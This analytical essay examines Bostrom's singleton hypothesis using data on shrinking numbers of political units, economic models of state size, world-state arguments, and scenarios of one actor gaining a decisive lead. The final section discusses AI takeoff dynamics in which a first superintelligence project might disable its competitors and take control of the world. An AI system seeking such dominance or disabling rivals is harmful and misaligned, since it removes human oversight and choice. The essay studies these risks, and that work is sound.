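# The singleton hypothesis: would a single global decision-making agency form, and would it last?

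## What a singleton is and what the hypothesis claims

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The singleton hypothesis is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) set out both ideas in a short note, *What is a Singleton?*. He developed it from informal remarks he had published in 2002, and it appeared in a journal in 2006. He took the word from set theory, where a singleton is a set with only one member.

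### The definition and its examples

Bostrom names two powers that the agency at the top would have. It could prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it could effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

Whether an agency is at "the highest level" depends on which other agencies it can interact with. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies or an alien civilisation close enough to interact with it. The universe could also hold many singletons, provided they were so far apart that none could affect another.

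A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could be a singleton. So could a friendly superintelligent machine (one that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains), if nothing else were strong enough to threaten it or thwart its plans. Bostrom's fourth example is a human mind that takes over the world after being copied into a computer and enhanced to superintelligence.

Bostrom's last two examples have no ruler. In one, all sufficiently advanced cultures might come to hold basically the same values, and the "agency" would consist of those values and everyone who holds them. In the other, a single moral code might spread everywhere because its followers favour one another, which gives outsiders a reason to join. This stretches the word "agency" a long way, but Bostrom still requires the code to be prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour by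 world society as a whole. A world in which everybody simply disapproved of cruelty would not qualify. An entry on the Effective Altruism Forum gives a looser definition, under which humanity is a singleton if it behaves roughly like a coherent agent.

According to Bostrom, all six cases share the ability to solve global coordination problems. A coordination problem is a situation in which all parties would gain from acting together, but each has reason not to do its part. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi interprets the spread of agriculture as a coordination problem. Farming produced more food from a given area than foraging did, so farmers became more numerous and tended to win fights over land. Foragers had to move away, die or take up farming themselves. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers, and most people would probably not have chosen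 the change. No band could stop it by refusing to farm, because a band that refused lost its land. Only something able to bind all the bands at once could have stopped it, and that was impossible with Stone Age technology.

World government in the ordinary sense is therefore one type of singleton among many. A singleton also need not be uniform inside. It could contain many different independent agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democratic state does now, and its inhabitants could decide what it did. A superintelligent machine might enforce a few background conditions, such as basic security, and otherwise be almost undetectable in daily life. Bostrom warns against picturing every singleton as a giant, rigid, micromanaging bureaucracy, though some would be. In an earlier paper, *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he allowed that a singleton must be monolithic in the trivial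 sense that it needs some procedure for settling its internal coordination problems. That paper also lists a stable alliance of leading powers as a possible form.

### Why anyone would want one, or fear one

Singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and Bostrom keeps this apart from the question of whether one will form. His case for a good one rests on problems that a multipolar world, meaning a world with several independent top-level powers, might be unable to solve:

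- Arms races are costly even without a war, and with powerful enough weapons they could end in extinction.
- A race to colonise space could burn up resources that all might have shared. Bostrom cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson which predicts this outcome in the absence of a singleton.
- One state, group or person might gain a decisive technological lead and use it to harm everyone else or to seize enormous resources. The winner might well form a singleton in doing so, as Bostrom admits, so the remedy he has in mind is a singleton that exists beforehand and spreads the gains more fairly.
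- Evolutionary competition might favour kinds of agents that nobody would want to inherit the world. A singleton could change what the competition rewards.

The last item has the most developed argument. *The Future of Human Evolution* describes a hypothetical region that taxes ruthlessly efficient ways of life to subsidise the ones people value. The region's population then evolves as its rulers wish, but the region becomes less productive than neighbours that impose no such tax. Selection now acts between regions, so the region loses ground or drops the policy. If its rulers foresee this, they may drop the policy early. A singleton avoids the problem because there is no higher level at which selection could act on it.

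Bostrom concludes from this that only a singleton could control evolution. Assadi lists three things that could stop competitive pressure: a world government, strong multilateral coordination, or a strong advantage of defence over attack. The disagreement is partly verbal, since a stable alliance of leading powers already counts as a singleton in Bostrom's usage. But defensive advantage is a real alternative to a singleton, because a region that nobody can conquer can survive even if it is less productive than its neighbours. Defensive advantage does little to stop competition for resources that no one owns yet, so the race for space would presumably continue.

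The main drawback of a singleton is that a bad one ruins a whole civilisation rather than a single country. Bostrom points out that when a state stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system today, other states may overtake it, invade it or intervene in it. Some of its people emigrate, techniques arrive from abroad, and the example of better-run societies encourages reformers and revolutionaries. None of these corrections would operate on a bad singleton, because they all depend on other societies outside it. A good singleton might reduce the risk by keeping a variety of societies within itself, but that safeguard depends on the singleton being good to begin with.

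Singletons also have lesser disadvantages. Some would add a layer of bureaucracy whose inefficiency could outweigh the gains from coordination. Trying to create a singleton by force while opponents still had significant power could be disastrous, and trying to prevent one could also be disastrous in other circumstances.

### What the hypothesis says about time

Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question but considers it "more likely true than not". He gives no numerical probability or date. He cites the historical trend toward larger political units and the chance that one actor gains what he elsewhere calls a decisive strategic advantage. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) quotes his definition of this advantage as superiority sufficient for "complete world domination". He also thinks people might come to support a singleton deliberately,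 particularly after a catastrophe that better coordination would have prevented. He also names considerations against the hypothesis, including cryptography, which could make centralised control harder.

The word "eventually" makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because if no singleton has formed by a given century, one could still form later. Extinction before a singleton formed would refute it. So would dispersal through space that made coordination permanently infeasible, which might happen if many independent groups sent colonists in different directions.

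The hypothesis also does not specify how long a singleton would last. A world state that formed in 2300 and fell apart in 2400 would make it true, provided that state was really a singleton. Bostrom makes a separate, weaker claim that a singleton, once formed, "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies develop far enough to prevent internal challenges from emerging. He does not say how likely that is.

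### Is a singleton stable by definition?

Suppose an empire conquers the whole world, faces no rival for eighty years, and then falls to a mutiny in its own army. If a singleton must be able to prevent all threats, including internal ones, then the empire apparently wasn't one, unless it had the means to stop the mutiny and failed to use them. On this reading, hardly anything that falls to its enemies was ever a singleton, so the claim that singletons last is true almost by definition.

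Bostrom has used the word in slightly different ways. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) gives the definition from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which requires only a single decision-making agency at the global level. By that definition, the empire was a singleton for eighty years and then stopped being one. *The Future of Human Evolution* also treats stability as separate from being a singleton. To be assured of stability, an alliance that already rules the world would still have to regulate its domestic affairs so that no challenge to its constitution could arise.

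One can partly reconcile these passages by reading the power to prevent threats as something an agency can have in one century and lose in the next. Then even the strict definition guarantees survival only while the power lasts, which would explain why Bostrom writes "might" when he discusses perpetual stability. But some of a singleton's persistence still comes from the definition.

Here, a dominant agency is one that has no rival of comparable power now, whether or not it can keep that position. A singleton, in the strict sense of the 2005 note, is a dominant agency that can also prevent threats to its supremacy. The empire in the example was certainly a dominant agency. The substantive question is whether a dominant agency could gain the power to prevent such threats, and then keep that power.

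This changes what counts as evidence for the hypothesis. If political units kept growing until only one remained, it would be a dominant agency but might not be a singleton, because it could still face internal threats such as disloyal generals. The same is true of a company or state that outpaced all its competitors in technology. Showing how rivals would disappear is therefore not enough to show that a singleton would form.

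### Lock-in, and what exactly might last

Much of the writing on whether such an order could last uses the term "lock-in", but writers define it differently. Toby Ord's *The precipice* (2020) uses it to classify existential catastrophes. Humanity loses its potential by "getting locked into a bad set of futures", which could mean extinction, a collapse of civilisation without recovery, or a dystopia without escape. *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2023) quotes a definition from Ord's book in which lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future become almost impossible to change.

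Finnveden and his co-authors object to defining lock-in as the impossibility of change, because one then has to specify which entities have which options, and this is often difficult. Suppose a regime staffs itself with officials whom it has designed to dislike change. Nothing would stop these officials from altering the system, but they never will. Finnveden and his co-authors therefore define lock-in by uncertainty. A feature of the long-term future becomes locked in at some time if, before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how it will turn out and, afterwards, far fewer possibilities have more than a trivial probability. When the feature is the values of all powerful actors, they call this global value lock-in.

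William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), calls this the best definition he knows, for much the same reason. In some of the central cases, those in power could change society but won't. The definition does have odd consequences. Lock-in doesn't require anything to stay constant. If the United States rather than China became the global hegemon, that could narrow the range of long-run outcomes even if the American system of government later changed beyond recognition. Nor is there a sharp line between lock-in and any other lasting influence, because "notable" and "significantly" are matters of degree. As Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede, the definition also does not distinguish a rash decision to fix one person's current opinions from the settled views of a society that has reflected for a long time and would still listen to a new argument.

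Their paper concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they take to mean AI that can perform all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that AGI would make it feasible to preserve a wide variety of values for millions of years. That claim is about values, whereas the blog Cold Takes defines lock-in as key things about society becoming fixed indefinitely. Its examples include who is in power and which ideologies dominate, but it doesn't separate the two. In a singleton, at least three different things might last: the unity of the order, the particular ruler, and the values the order pursues.

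A world can stay unified even when its ruler and the ruler's values are replaced. For example, if a general with different aims deposes a world dictator and takes over the same ministries and army, one agency is still at the top.

A singleton can end while its ruler stays in power, for example if the ruler of a whole solar system loses the outer colonies but keeps Earth. The ruler's values can also change. MacAskill allows that a global dictator might reflect at length or choose to cede power later, so even a permanent dictator might not pursue the same goals forever.

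Values can outlast both a singleton and the people who founded it. The founders of the United States are long dead, and MacAskill thinks some of their values have persisted in recognisable form for over 250 years. If a world republic broke up into ten states and each kept the old constitution, the singleton would be gone, but its principles would still govern everyone.

All three could last together. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AGI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. The ruler would not die and his subordinates would share his aims, so the regime would be much less likely to split or change course in the usual ways. If it ruled the world, there would be no outsiders to interfere. MacAskill still thinks it matters much more whether values persist than whether any individual or regime survives.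 In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson complains that MacAskill conflates two ways values could stop changing. In one, an immortal power takes over the world and prevents deviation. In the other, decentralised competition in a stable universe makes the fittest values the most common, with no one in charge.

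## The historical trend toward larger political units

Bostrom supports the singleton hypothesis with a historical trend toward larger forms of organisation. People lived in hunter-gatherer bands, then in chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and states have since set up regional alliances and international bodies. He cites *Nonzero* (1999), in which the journalist Robert Wright argues that societies tend to grow in scale and complexity because cooperation is beneficial. Bostrom infers that the trend will end in a singleton if it continues.

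A chiefdom or a nation state can enforce its orders within its territory. But most international bodies, the last steps in the sequence, depend on their member states for money and soldiers, so they can multiply without any state giving up its independence. The sequence is therefore good evidence for a singleton only if the number of independent powers is shrinking.

### Carneiro's count of independent units

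In his 2005 lecture *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, the anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated that about half a million independent political units existed around 1500 BC, more than at any other time. Most were single villages. By his count, 193 remained in 2005. He called the decline almost irresistible and thought it would clearly end in the political unification of the world.

Carneiro attributes the growth of political units to war between groups that have nowhere to go. He had lived among the Kuikuru of central Brazil, whose farming was more productive than that of the Inca. Yet the Kuikuru lived in one independent village of about 145 people, while the Inca ruled some ten million. In the Amazon, a defeated village could move away and clear new forest. In the valleys of coastal Peru, villages were surrounded by desert, mountains and sea, so once the land was full, the losers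 had to stay and submit. The winners became chiefdoms, and some chiefdoms conquered others and became states.

On this account, growth depends on the losers being unable to leave. That condition now holds over nearly all of the Earth's land, though it might not hold in space. Conquest also leaves a state with subjects who want to leave. The chiefdom of Coosa, in what is now Georgia, kept the chiefs of its conquered neighbours in office, and one of them later stopped paying tribute and broke away. Powhatan, who ruled 163 villages in Virginia, replaced conquered chiefs with his brothers and sons.

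In 1978 Carneiro projected that the number of political units would fall to one around the year 2300, but in 2005 he said that a world state, if it came, would take "hundreds of years, maybe thousands". If the number fell at the constant percentage rate implied by his own two figures, half a million and 193, it would reach one only around 4350. An earlier date requires the decline to speed up, and Carneiro (1970) claimed in *A Theory of the Origin of the State* that villages had merged into larger units at an increasing pace.

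The trend toward larger political units has reversed since the mid-twentieth century, which a comparison of 1500 BC with 2005 does not show. According to Gancia, Ponzetto and Ventura (2016), in *Globalization and Political Structure*, the number of countries fell from 125 to 54 between 1830 and 1914, but it has risen to more than 190 since 1950. The Tufts Daily's *Economics of the size of nations* (2005) gives 76 independent countries at the end of the Second World War and 191 members of the United Nations sixty years later.

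Another weakness of a simple count is that it gives Tuvalu the same weight as China. This affects both the ancient decline and the modern rise. The count falls steeply when villages are absorbed into chiefdoms, even if no large power has grown, and it rises by twenty when an empire releases twenty small islands, even though the distribution of power has barely changed. The count since 1945 shows that many more peoples have gained legal independence, but not whether power has spread as well.

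### Taagepera's measure of concentration

The political scientist Rein Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, avoided this problem by giving large states more weight. He took each state's share of the world's land (excluding Antarctica), squared the shares, added them up and divided one by the result:

N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

He called N the effective number of polities, or independent political units. If two states each hold half the land, N is 2. If one state holds 90 per cent and ten others hold 1 per cent each, there are eleven states but N is only about 1.2. Small states hardly affect the result, which helps because historians know least about them. He took the boundaries from the coloured patches in historical atlases.

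By this measure, the effective number fell from perhaps a million before the first states to 24 in 1995, though Taagepera described the first figure as extremely rough. Most of the decline follows an exponential curve, N = 1300e^(−0.0019t), where t is the year AD. On this curve, the effective number halves about every 365 years and reaches one around the year 3800. Actual values differ from the curve by up to a factor of ten. Even so, Taagepera thought it highly unlikely that a world state would appear, even briefly, before about 2600.

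Decolonisation raised the effective number much less than it raised the simple count. The effective number was lowest in 1925, at 9, when the British Empire held about a quarter of the world's land. It rose to 19 by 1990 and to 24 after the Soviet Union broke up. The long-term trend curve gives about 29 for 1995, so the world was still slightly more concentrated by area than the trend would predict. Taagepera calculated that the number would stay below 30 even if Russia lost all its non-Russian republics, Canada lost Quebec, China lost Tibet, and India lost Kashmir and the Sikh region.

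Population figures favour the singleton hypothesis much less than land figures do. Calculated from each state's share of the world's people, the effective number of states was about 5 around AD 100 and again after 1800. By 1995 it had risen to 15, more than twice what the fitted curve gives for that year. The concentration of people in the largest states therefore showed no lasting increase over nineteen centuries. This result depends heavily on China, which held 37 per cent of humanity in 1800 and 21 per cent in 1995. A curve fitted to all five thousand years still slopes down and reaches one around AD 4300, but the slope comes mostly from the ancient data.

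I think population is a better guide to power than land area, because empty land inflates the area figures. As Taagepera points out, many record-breaking empires grew by claiming deserts, steppe and tundra. States have now claimed nearly all such land, so they can expand further only by conquering other states or uniting with them voluntarily.

The forecast also depends on the choice of curve. If the number of states declines exponentially, it must reach one at some date. In earlier work, Taagepera had fitted the area of the largest state with a logistic curve, which flattens out as it nears the total land area, and he expected no stable, nearly worldwide empire within the next thousand years. Taagepera and Nemčok (2024), in *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, later projected a single state by about the year 3700 based on area and 5000 based on population, with a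 combined estimate of 4600. They add that projections are not predictions and that the number and size of states have often changed drastically within a hundred years.

Neither series explains why states grow. Taagepera found sudden increases in size around 3000 BC, 600 BC and, less certainly, AD 1600. He connects the 600 BC increase with better methods of controlling provincial governors, and the AD 1600 increase with the compass and later the telegraph. Christopher Chase-Dunn and colleagues also describe a pattern of rise and fall with occasional upward sweeps. If growth comes in sweeps, another invention could bring a world state much sooner than any curve suggests, or there might never be another sweep.

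### Why countries have the size they do

The economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore offered an explanation in *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997). A larger country spreads the fixed costs of government over more taxpayers, but its citizens differ more in what they want from government. The best size balances these two effects.

In the simplest version, the world's population is spread evenly along a line of length 1. A person's position on the line represents both where they live and what policies they prefer. Each country is a segment of the line with its government in the middle. Every government costs k, however large its country. A citizen gets a benefit g from a government at their own position, and the benefit falls by ga for each unit of distance between them.

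If there are N equal countries, each has length 1/N. The average citizen is then 1/(4N) away from the government and loses ga/(4N). The N governments together cost kN, which is also the cost per person, because the population has size 1. The total loss per person is therefore

L(N) = ga/(4N) + kN.

Adding a country reduces the first term and increases the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives k = ga/(4N²), so the efficient number of countries is

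N* = √(ga/4k).

Suppose that g = 1, a = 1 and k = 0.01. Then N* = √25 = 5.

| Number of countries | Loss from distance | Cost of governments | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.010 | 0.260 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.020 | 0.145 |
| 5 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.100 | 0.125 |

Voting tends to produce more countries than this. According to the Independent Institute's review of the two economists' later book, a majority can divide a country, but a merger needs a majority in each of the two countries. Suppose a country of length s considers splitting in half, with a new capital in the middle of each half. Half the population lives between a new capital and the outer border, and would be s/4 closer to its government. People near the old capital would lose, because they would now live at a border. Everyone would pay k/s more in tax. A majority therefore wants the split whenever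 gas/4 is greater than k/s, which is true whenever there are fewer than N* countries.

Mergers are hard to get approved. If two countries of length s merge, half the people in each end up s/2 farther from the capital and save only k/(2s) in tax, so they refuse unless there are already more than 2N* countries. Under this rule the world can settle anywhere between N* and 2N* countries (five to ten in the example). This agrees with the general result in *On the Number and Size of Nations*, that there will usually be too many countries.

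N* falls to one when k = ga/4. In the example, a government would have to cost 25 times as much, or distance would have to matter one twenty-fifth as much. Because the number of countries must be whole, one state is more efficient than two once k exceeds ga/8, or 0.125 in the example. But a majority would vote to split a world state at any k below 0.25. At k = 0.2, a split would leave the average person worse off by 0.075, yet 55 per cent of people would gain from it and vote for it. So a democratic world state could be the most efficient arrangement and still break up.

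In the model, democratisation also leads to secessions, and economic integration raises the number of countries. Both results bear on the years since 1945. Integration has this effect because a small country that trades freely can sell to everyone instead of relying on its small home market. Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg, in *Economic Integration and Political Disintegration*, tested this against the history of secessions and new states and found support for it. Federico Etro extended the model to cover change over time and found that countries can keep shrinking as globalisation increases. On this view, the rise in the number of states is more than a temporary interruption of the long trend. Alesina and Spolaore (2015), in *What's Happening to the Number and Size of Nations?*, expected the demand for autonomy to remain high as long as the world stays democratic.

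Defence, by contrast, favours larger countries, because they can share its cost among more people. Alesina and Spolaore (2000) added defence to the model in *Conflict, Defense Spending and the Number of Nations*. But a world state would lose this advantage as soon as it had conquered or absorbed its last foreign enemy, because it would have no one left to defend against.

The basic model applies to borders that people choose, so it does not cover conquest. It also assumes that one government supplies everything. A world government that controlled only the most dangerous weapons and left schools, language and most taxes to its provinces would impose a much smaller loss from distance. Such a singleton could be efficient even if a centralised world state were not.

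### Arguments that a world state is coming

Other writers base their case on the dangers of a divided world. *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025) reviews several of these arguments. The oldest it discusses in detail is nuclear one-worldism. James Burnham argued in 1947 that nuclear weapons would lead either to the destruction of civilisation or to a world empire with a monopoly on them. Even a small state with nuclear weapons can destroy a large one, so every state has more reason to accept a common power that would protect it. Daniel Deudney shares much of this diagnosis but thinks states could restrain one another's weapons without forming a world state.

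Almost eighty years later, neither of Burnham's outcomes has occurred, and he could still be right about the long run. But nuclear weapons also make conquest much more dangerous for the conqueror, and Carneiro thinks most large states formed through conquest. Nuclear weapons may therefore have made a world state more desirable while ruling out the usual way of forming one.

The political scientist Alexander Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State is Inevitable*, adds a second motive, the desire for recognition, which means acceptance by others as a subject with rights and legitimate standing. People and groups want this so much that they sometimes sacrifice their security for it. A relationship in which only one side gets recognition is unstable for two reasons. The other side will keep struggling for it, and suppressing that struggle takes resources. The dominant side is also dissatisfied, because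 recognition from people it considers inferior is worth little.

Wendt thinks this struggle moves the world through five stages: a system of states, a society of states, a world society, collective security and a world state. As states come to recognise one another, they fight for more limited aims. Rogue states remain a threat, so the others agree to defend one another. But any member can still withdraw its recognition and leave. Wendt argues that only a world state is stable in the long run, because only a world state can turn recognition into an enforceable right. Meanwhile, states that fear one another develop more destructive weapons, which makes each unstable stage harder to bear. He guesses that a world state will emerge within 100 to 200 years, though he puts a question mark after the 200 and says his argument doesn't depend on the date.

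Bostrom's singleton would rely on surveillance and similar technologies to last, whereas Wendt's world state would last because no group has an unmet claim to recognition. By Wendt's account, a world dictatorship that humiliated its subjects would be unstable however good its surveillance. His world state also need not have a single army or a central decision-making body, so it might not be a singleton.

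Wendt is in a small minority among theorists of international relations, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* calls him "somewhat of an outlier". Vaughn Shannon objected in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* (2005) that the argument both neglects human agency and relies on it. If the process depends on people's choices, people could choose otherwise. Shannon also thought calling a world state inevitable distracts from the more useful question of what conditions would make one possible.

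Wendt compares the formation of a world state to the growth of an embryo, which develops into an adult unless disease or death interrupts it. We know that puppies become dogs because we have seen it happen many times, but there is only one international system, and nobody has seen it mature. The desire for recognition also often leads people to demand their own state, as it did in many colonies after 1945. Wendt allows for such reversals, but he sets no deadline, so no number of them would count against his theory.

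John Mearsheimer denies that a world state is feasible. He is a realist, meaning that he thinks states put their own survival first because no authority stands above them. According to Jebari and Adler, he thinks states will not submit to institutions peacefully, because powerful states use institutions as tools. He also thinks one state could not conquer the rest. A state can dominate its own region, but oceans make it too difficult to project enough military power to control distant regions. Mearsheimer calls this the "stopping power of water".

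Jebari and Adler reply that technology has been weakening the barrier of the oceans for two centuries. Nuclear-powered fleets, long-endurance drones, space-based equipment and cyber weapons would give a future hegemon a far longer reach than the British Empire had. This answers the claim about oceans well, but is weaker against the claim that nobody could conquer the world, because a defender can use the same technologies, and a nuclear arsenal deters nearby invaders as well as distant ones. Jebari and Adler mention Mearsheimer's other objection, that states will not give up their sovereignty peacefully, but leave it to his liberal critics to answer.

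### Larger states or denser cooperation?

Jebari and Adler expect a "world system of governance" rather than a world state. By this they mean global institutions that reduce the risk of war, settle disputes with an authority that states accept as legitimate, and make cooperation much easier. A worldwide version of the European Union would qualify. If such a system emerges, they think it will probably do so within a few centuries, because international institutions have grown quickly and trade has risen from about 25 per cent of world output in 1972 to 63 per cent in 2022.

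The difference between a union and a state may not matter much for their purpose, which is to show that the risk of human extinction could fall, but it matters a great deal for the singleton hypothesis. Members of the European Union keep their own armies and most of their taxes, and they can leave, as Britain did. A world union on those terms could settle many disputes, but it could not prevent threats to its own supremacy, so it would not be a singleton on the strict definition.

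Growing trade is also weak evidence for political unification, since in Alesina and Spolaore's model trade makes small states more viable. Gancia and colleagues suggest that countries gained access to larger markets by becoming larger during the nineteenth-century period of globalisation, but by forming economic unions during the more recent one. These unions let countries trade across borders while keeping the borders in place. If they are right, cooperation has become a substitute for larger states, at least in economic matters.

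The recent evidence therefore supports denser cooperation much better than it supports a singleton. The longer record gives weak support for a singleton, since land has become far more concentrated over five thousand years, though population has not since Roman times. A lasting transfer of armed force from the major states to a common authority would be stronger evidence, and neither the growth of trade nor the number of international bodies amounts to that.

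## How one actor could pull ahead of all others

Conquest and merger took thousands of years to reduce half a million independent political units to about two hundred. Some writers on AI think a single actor could get ahead of all the others within a few years or less. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) asks whether the first project to build a superintelligent machine would gain a decisive strategic advantage, and whether it would then use that advantage to suppress its competitors and form a singleton. These are separate questions because a project that could take over the world might choose not to.

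### How a breakthrough could widen a lead

Bostrom writes the speed at which a system's intelligence improves as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design work that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, human engineers do most of the design work. After a point Bostrom calls the crossover, the system does most of it, so each improvement makes the system better at finding the next one.

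If the design work grows in proportion to the system's intelligence and recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving the system) stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls, intelligence grows even faster. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel and intelligence grows linearly.

Bostrom expects recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, to be low around the human level. Hanson doubts that one insight could put a project far ahead. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) quotes him recalling that in nine years of AI research he never saw a choice of architecture make a huge difference, and that getting many details right mattered more. Physical experiments could also be a bottleneck. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), AI would speed up mathematics and computer science more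 than drug development or high-energy physics, where experiments are slow or expensive.

Whether the leader ends up alone depends on how its lead compares with the length of the takeoff, the rise from roughly human-level AI to AI far more capable than all of humanity combined. In six technology races between the United States and the Soviet Union that Bostrom examined, including those for the atomic bomb and the first satellite, the loser was between one month and five years behind. If a takeoff lasted only days or weeks, the first project would almost certainly finish its takeoff before the second began. If it lasted decades, several projects would probably go through it at the same time.

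A takeoff of months or years could leave one project dominant or several in competition. In Bostrom's example, a project takes nine months to reach the crossover, when its system begins to drive its own progress, and three more to reach superintelligence. The leader starts six months before its nearest rival. Their takeoffs overlap, but the leader has a superintelligence by month 12, three months before the rival reaches the crossover. Bostrom thinks this would be enough to disable the competing projects.

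### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose that two rivals both double their power every d months, and that the follower reaches each level L months after the leader. The leader doubles L/d times during the lag, so the ratio of their power is

2^(L/d).

For a lag of six months:

| Doubling time | Leader's power relative to the follower's |
|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.19 |
| 12 months | 1.41 |
| 6 months | 2 |
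| 3 months | 4 |
| 1 month | 64 |

The follower is six months behind in every row. If power doubles every two years, the leader is 19 per cent more powerful, an advantage the follower might offset with better tactics or an ally. If power doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as powerful. The follower would then have to cut its lag to about a week to limit the leader's advantage to 19 per cent.

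If the doubling time keeps shrinking, an actor with a constant lead in time keeps growing relative to its rival. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this with an economy whose size at time t is e^(t²). An actor one unit of time ahead on this curve is about 20 times as large as its rival when the rival is at t = 1, and about 150 times as large when the rival is at t = 2. *The polarity problem*, a draft on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents a similar comparison as a natural first thought, that one AI system is likely to end up in control if it gains power quickly relative to the lag before the next one.

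The formula assumes that leader and follower are on the same path. A small project would need a much larger gain to overtake the whole world. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who wrote a guest section for Grace's post, estimates that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else. That is a little over 13 doublings, which would take about 13 months at one doubling a month or almost 27 years at one every two years. Christiano considers such a jump conceivable but unlikely.

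### Outgrowing the world without conquest

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), an essay he calls speculative, examines whether the leading country in AI could outgrow everyone else. Countries have recently doubled their output roughly every 30 years. If two economies grow at the same percentage rate, their relative sizes stay the same. Davidson thinks AGI could end this pattern, because countries could turn output into more labour, in the form of computers and robots, which would produce more output. The percentage growth rate would then rise as the economy grew, so a larger economy could pull further ahead. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

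In the simplest version, there is no trade and no copying of technology, and an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size Y:

dY/dt = kY², which gives Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t).

Suppose two economies start with 60 and 40 per cent of world output, and the larger one initially grows one and a half times as fast. Let T be the time at which the larger economy's output becomes infinite under the formula.

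| Time | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 0.5T | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 0.9T | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 0.99T | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Neither side has attacked the other, and the smaller economy has almost tripled. But no real economy can become infinite, so growth must stop following the formula before T. The larger economy has to grow 16-fold to reach a 90 per cent share and 196-fold to reach 99 per cent. If shortages of energy or materials ended the acceleration after the larger economy had grown fivefold, its share would be about 78 per cent.

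Countries that trade with each other can count as a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it tried to outgrow the rest of the world alone, the other three quarters could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to begin with. The United States and its allies together already have that much. Davidson also thinks the United States could pass half by itself, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, from 1:3 to 8:3, its share would be 73 per cent, close to Davidson's figure of about 70.

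No country can make everything it needs, and advanced computer chips depend on specialised firms in many places. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and with growth this fast it would soon make up the loss. It could also separate gradually, or get favourable terms by threatening to separate. Davidson's example assumes the break hurts every country equally. If a leader with 60 per cent of world output lost two thirds of its output while the others lost only one third, its share would fall to 43 per cent, and the others could outgrow it.

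A single company would find this much harder. Davidson supposes that a company has a monopoly on the best AI and owns $1 trillion worth of factories, robots and other physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. The company would need nine doublings to overtake the rest of the world, so if its monopoly lasted nine months, its capital would have to double every month. Davidson had estimated a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI, and at that rate overtaking would take about nine years. He later added that the company might have much better AI than this by the time it began, which makes the plan more plausible. He still considers it unlikely, partly because the government would have strong reasons to step in.

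### Copying and theft

Davidson regards the spread of technology as the most serious objection to his argument. Followers can copy what a leader had to discover, which is how Japan and China grew faster than the United States for long periods. AI developers also reveal a lot through ordinary business. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, it published a graph of how performance rose with computing power. Davidson thinks this graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. A rival can also train its own model on the outputs of one it rents, take apart a robot it buys, or steal other information by hacking and spying.

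The leader also has a strong incentive to sell its AI's services abroad, because the AI would be most valuable in combination with factories, raw materials and workers, and most of these are in other countries. An American system might show German workers how to build better robots in an existing factory, and those robots would then build the next generation there. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid its own companies to make very profitable sales, and Chinese companies might take the customers.

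Davidson concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely candidate is a bloc of the United States and its allies that extends existing controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized control of the US government might also attempt it.

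One reader disagreed in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, arguing that once AIs do the research, no human employee needs to know the secrets, so foreign governments have nobody to bribe or recruit. The reader thinks even a small nation could outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. This is a good answer to leaks from employees, but less so to leaks through the products the leader sells, and a small nation would need to sell a lot to pay for imported chips and materials. Secrecy about software might also not last long enough. If software stopped improving after a year but factories took another ten years to multiply, a follower could match the leader's AI and still have time to build.

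### Making a temporary lead permanent

Even a country with 90 per cent of world output might not keep that share. Once its technology could improve no further, other countries would catch up. Davidson thinks the leader could avoid this by claiming the resources of space while it was still ahead.

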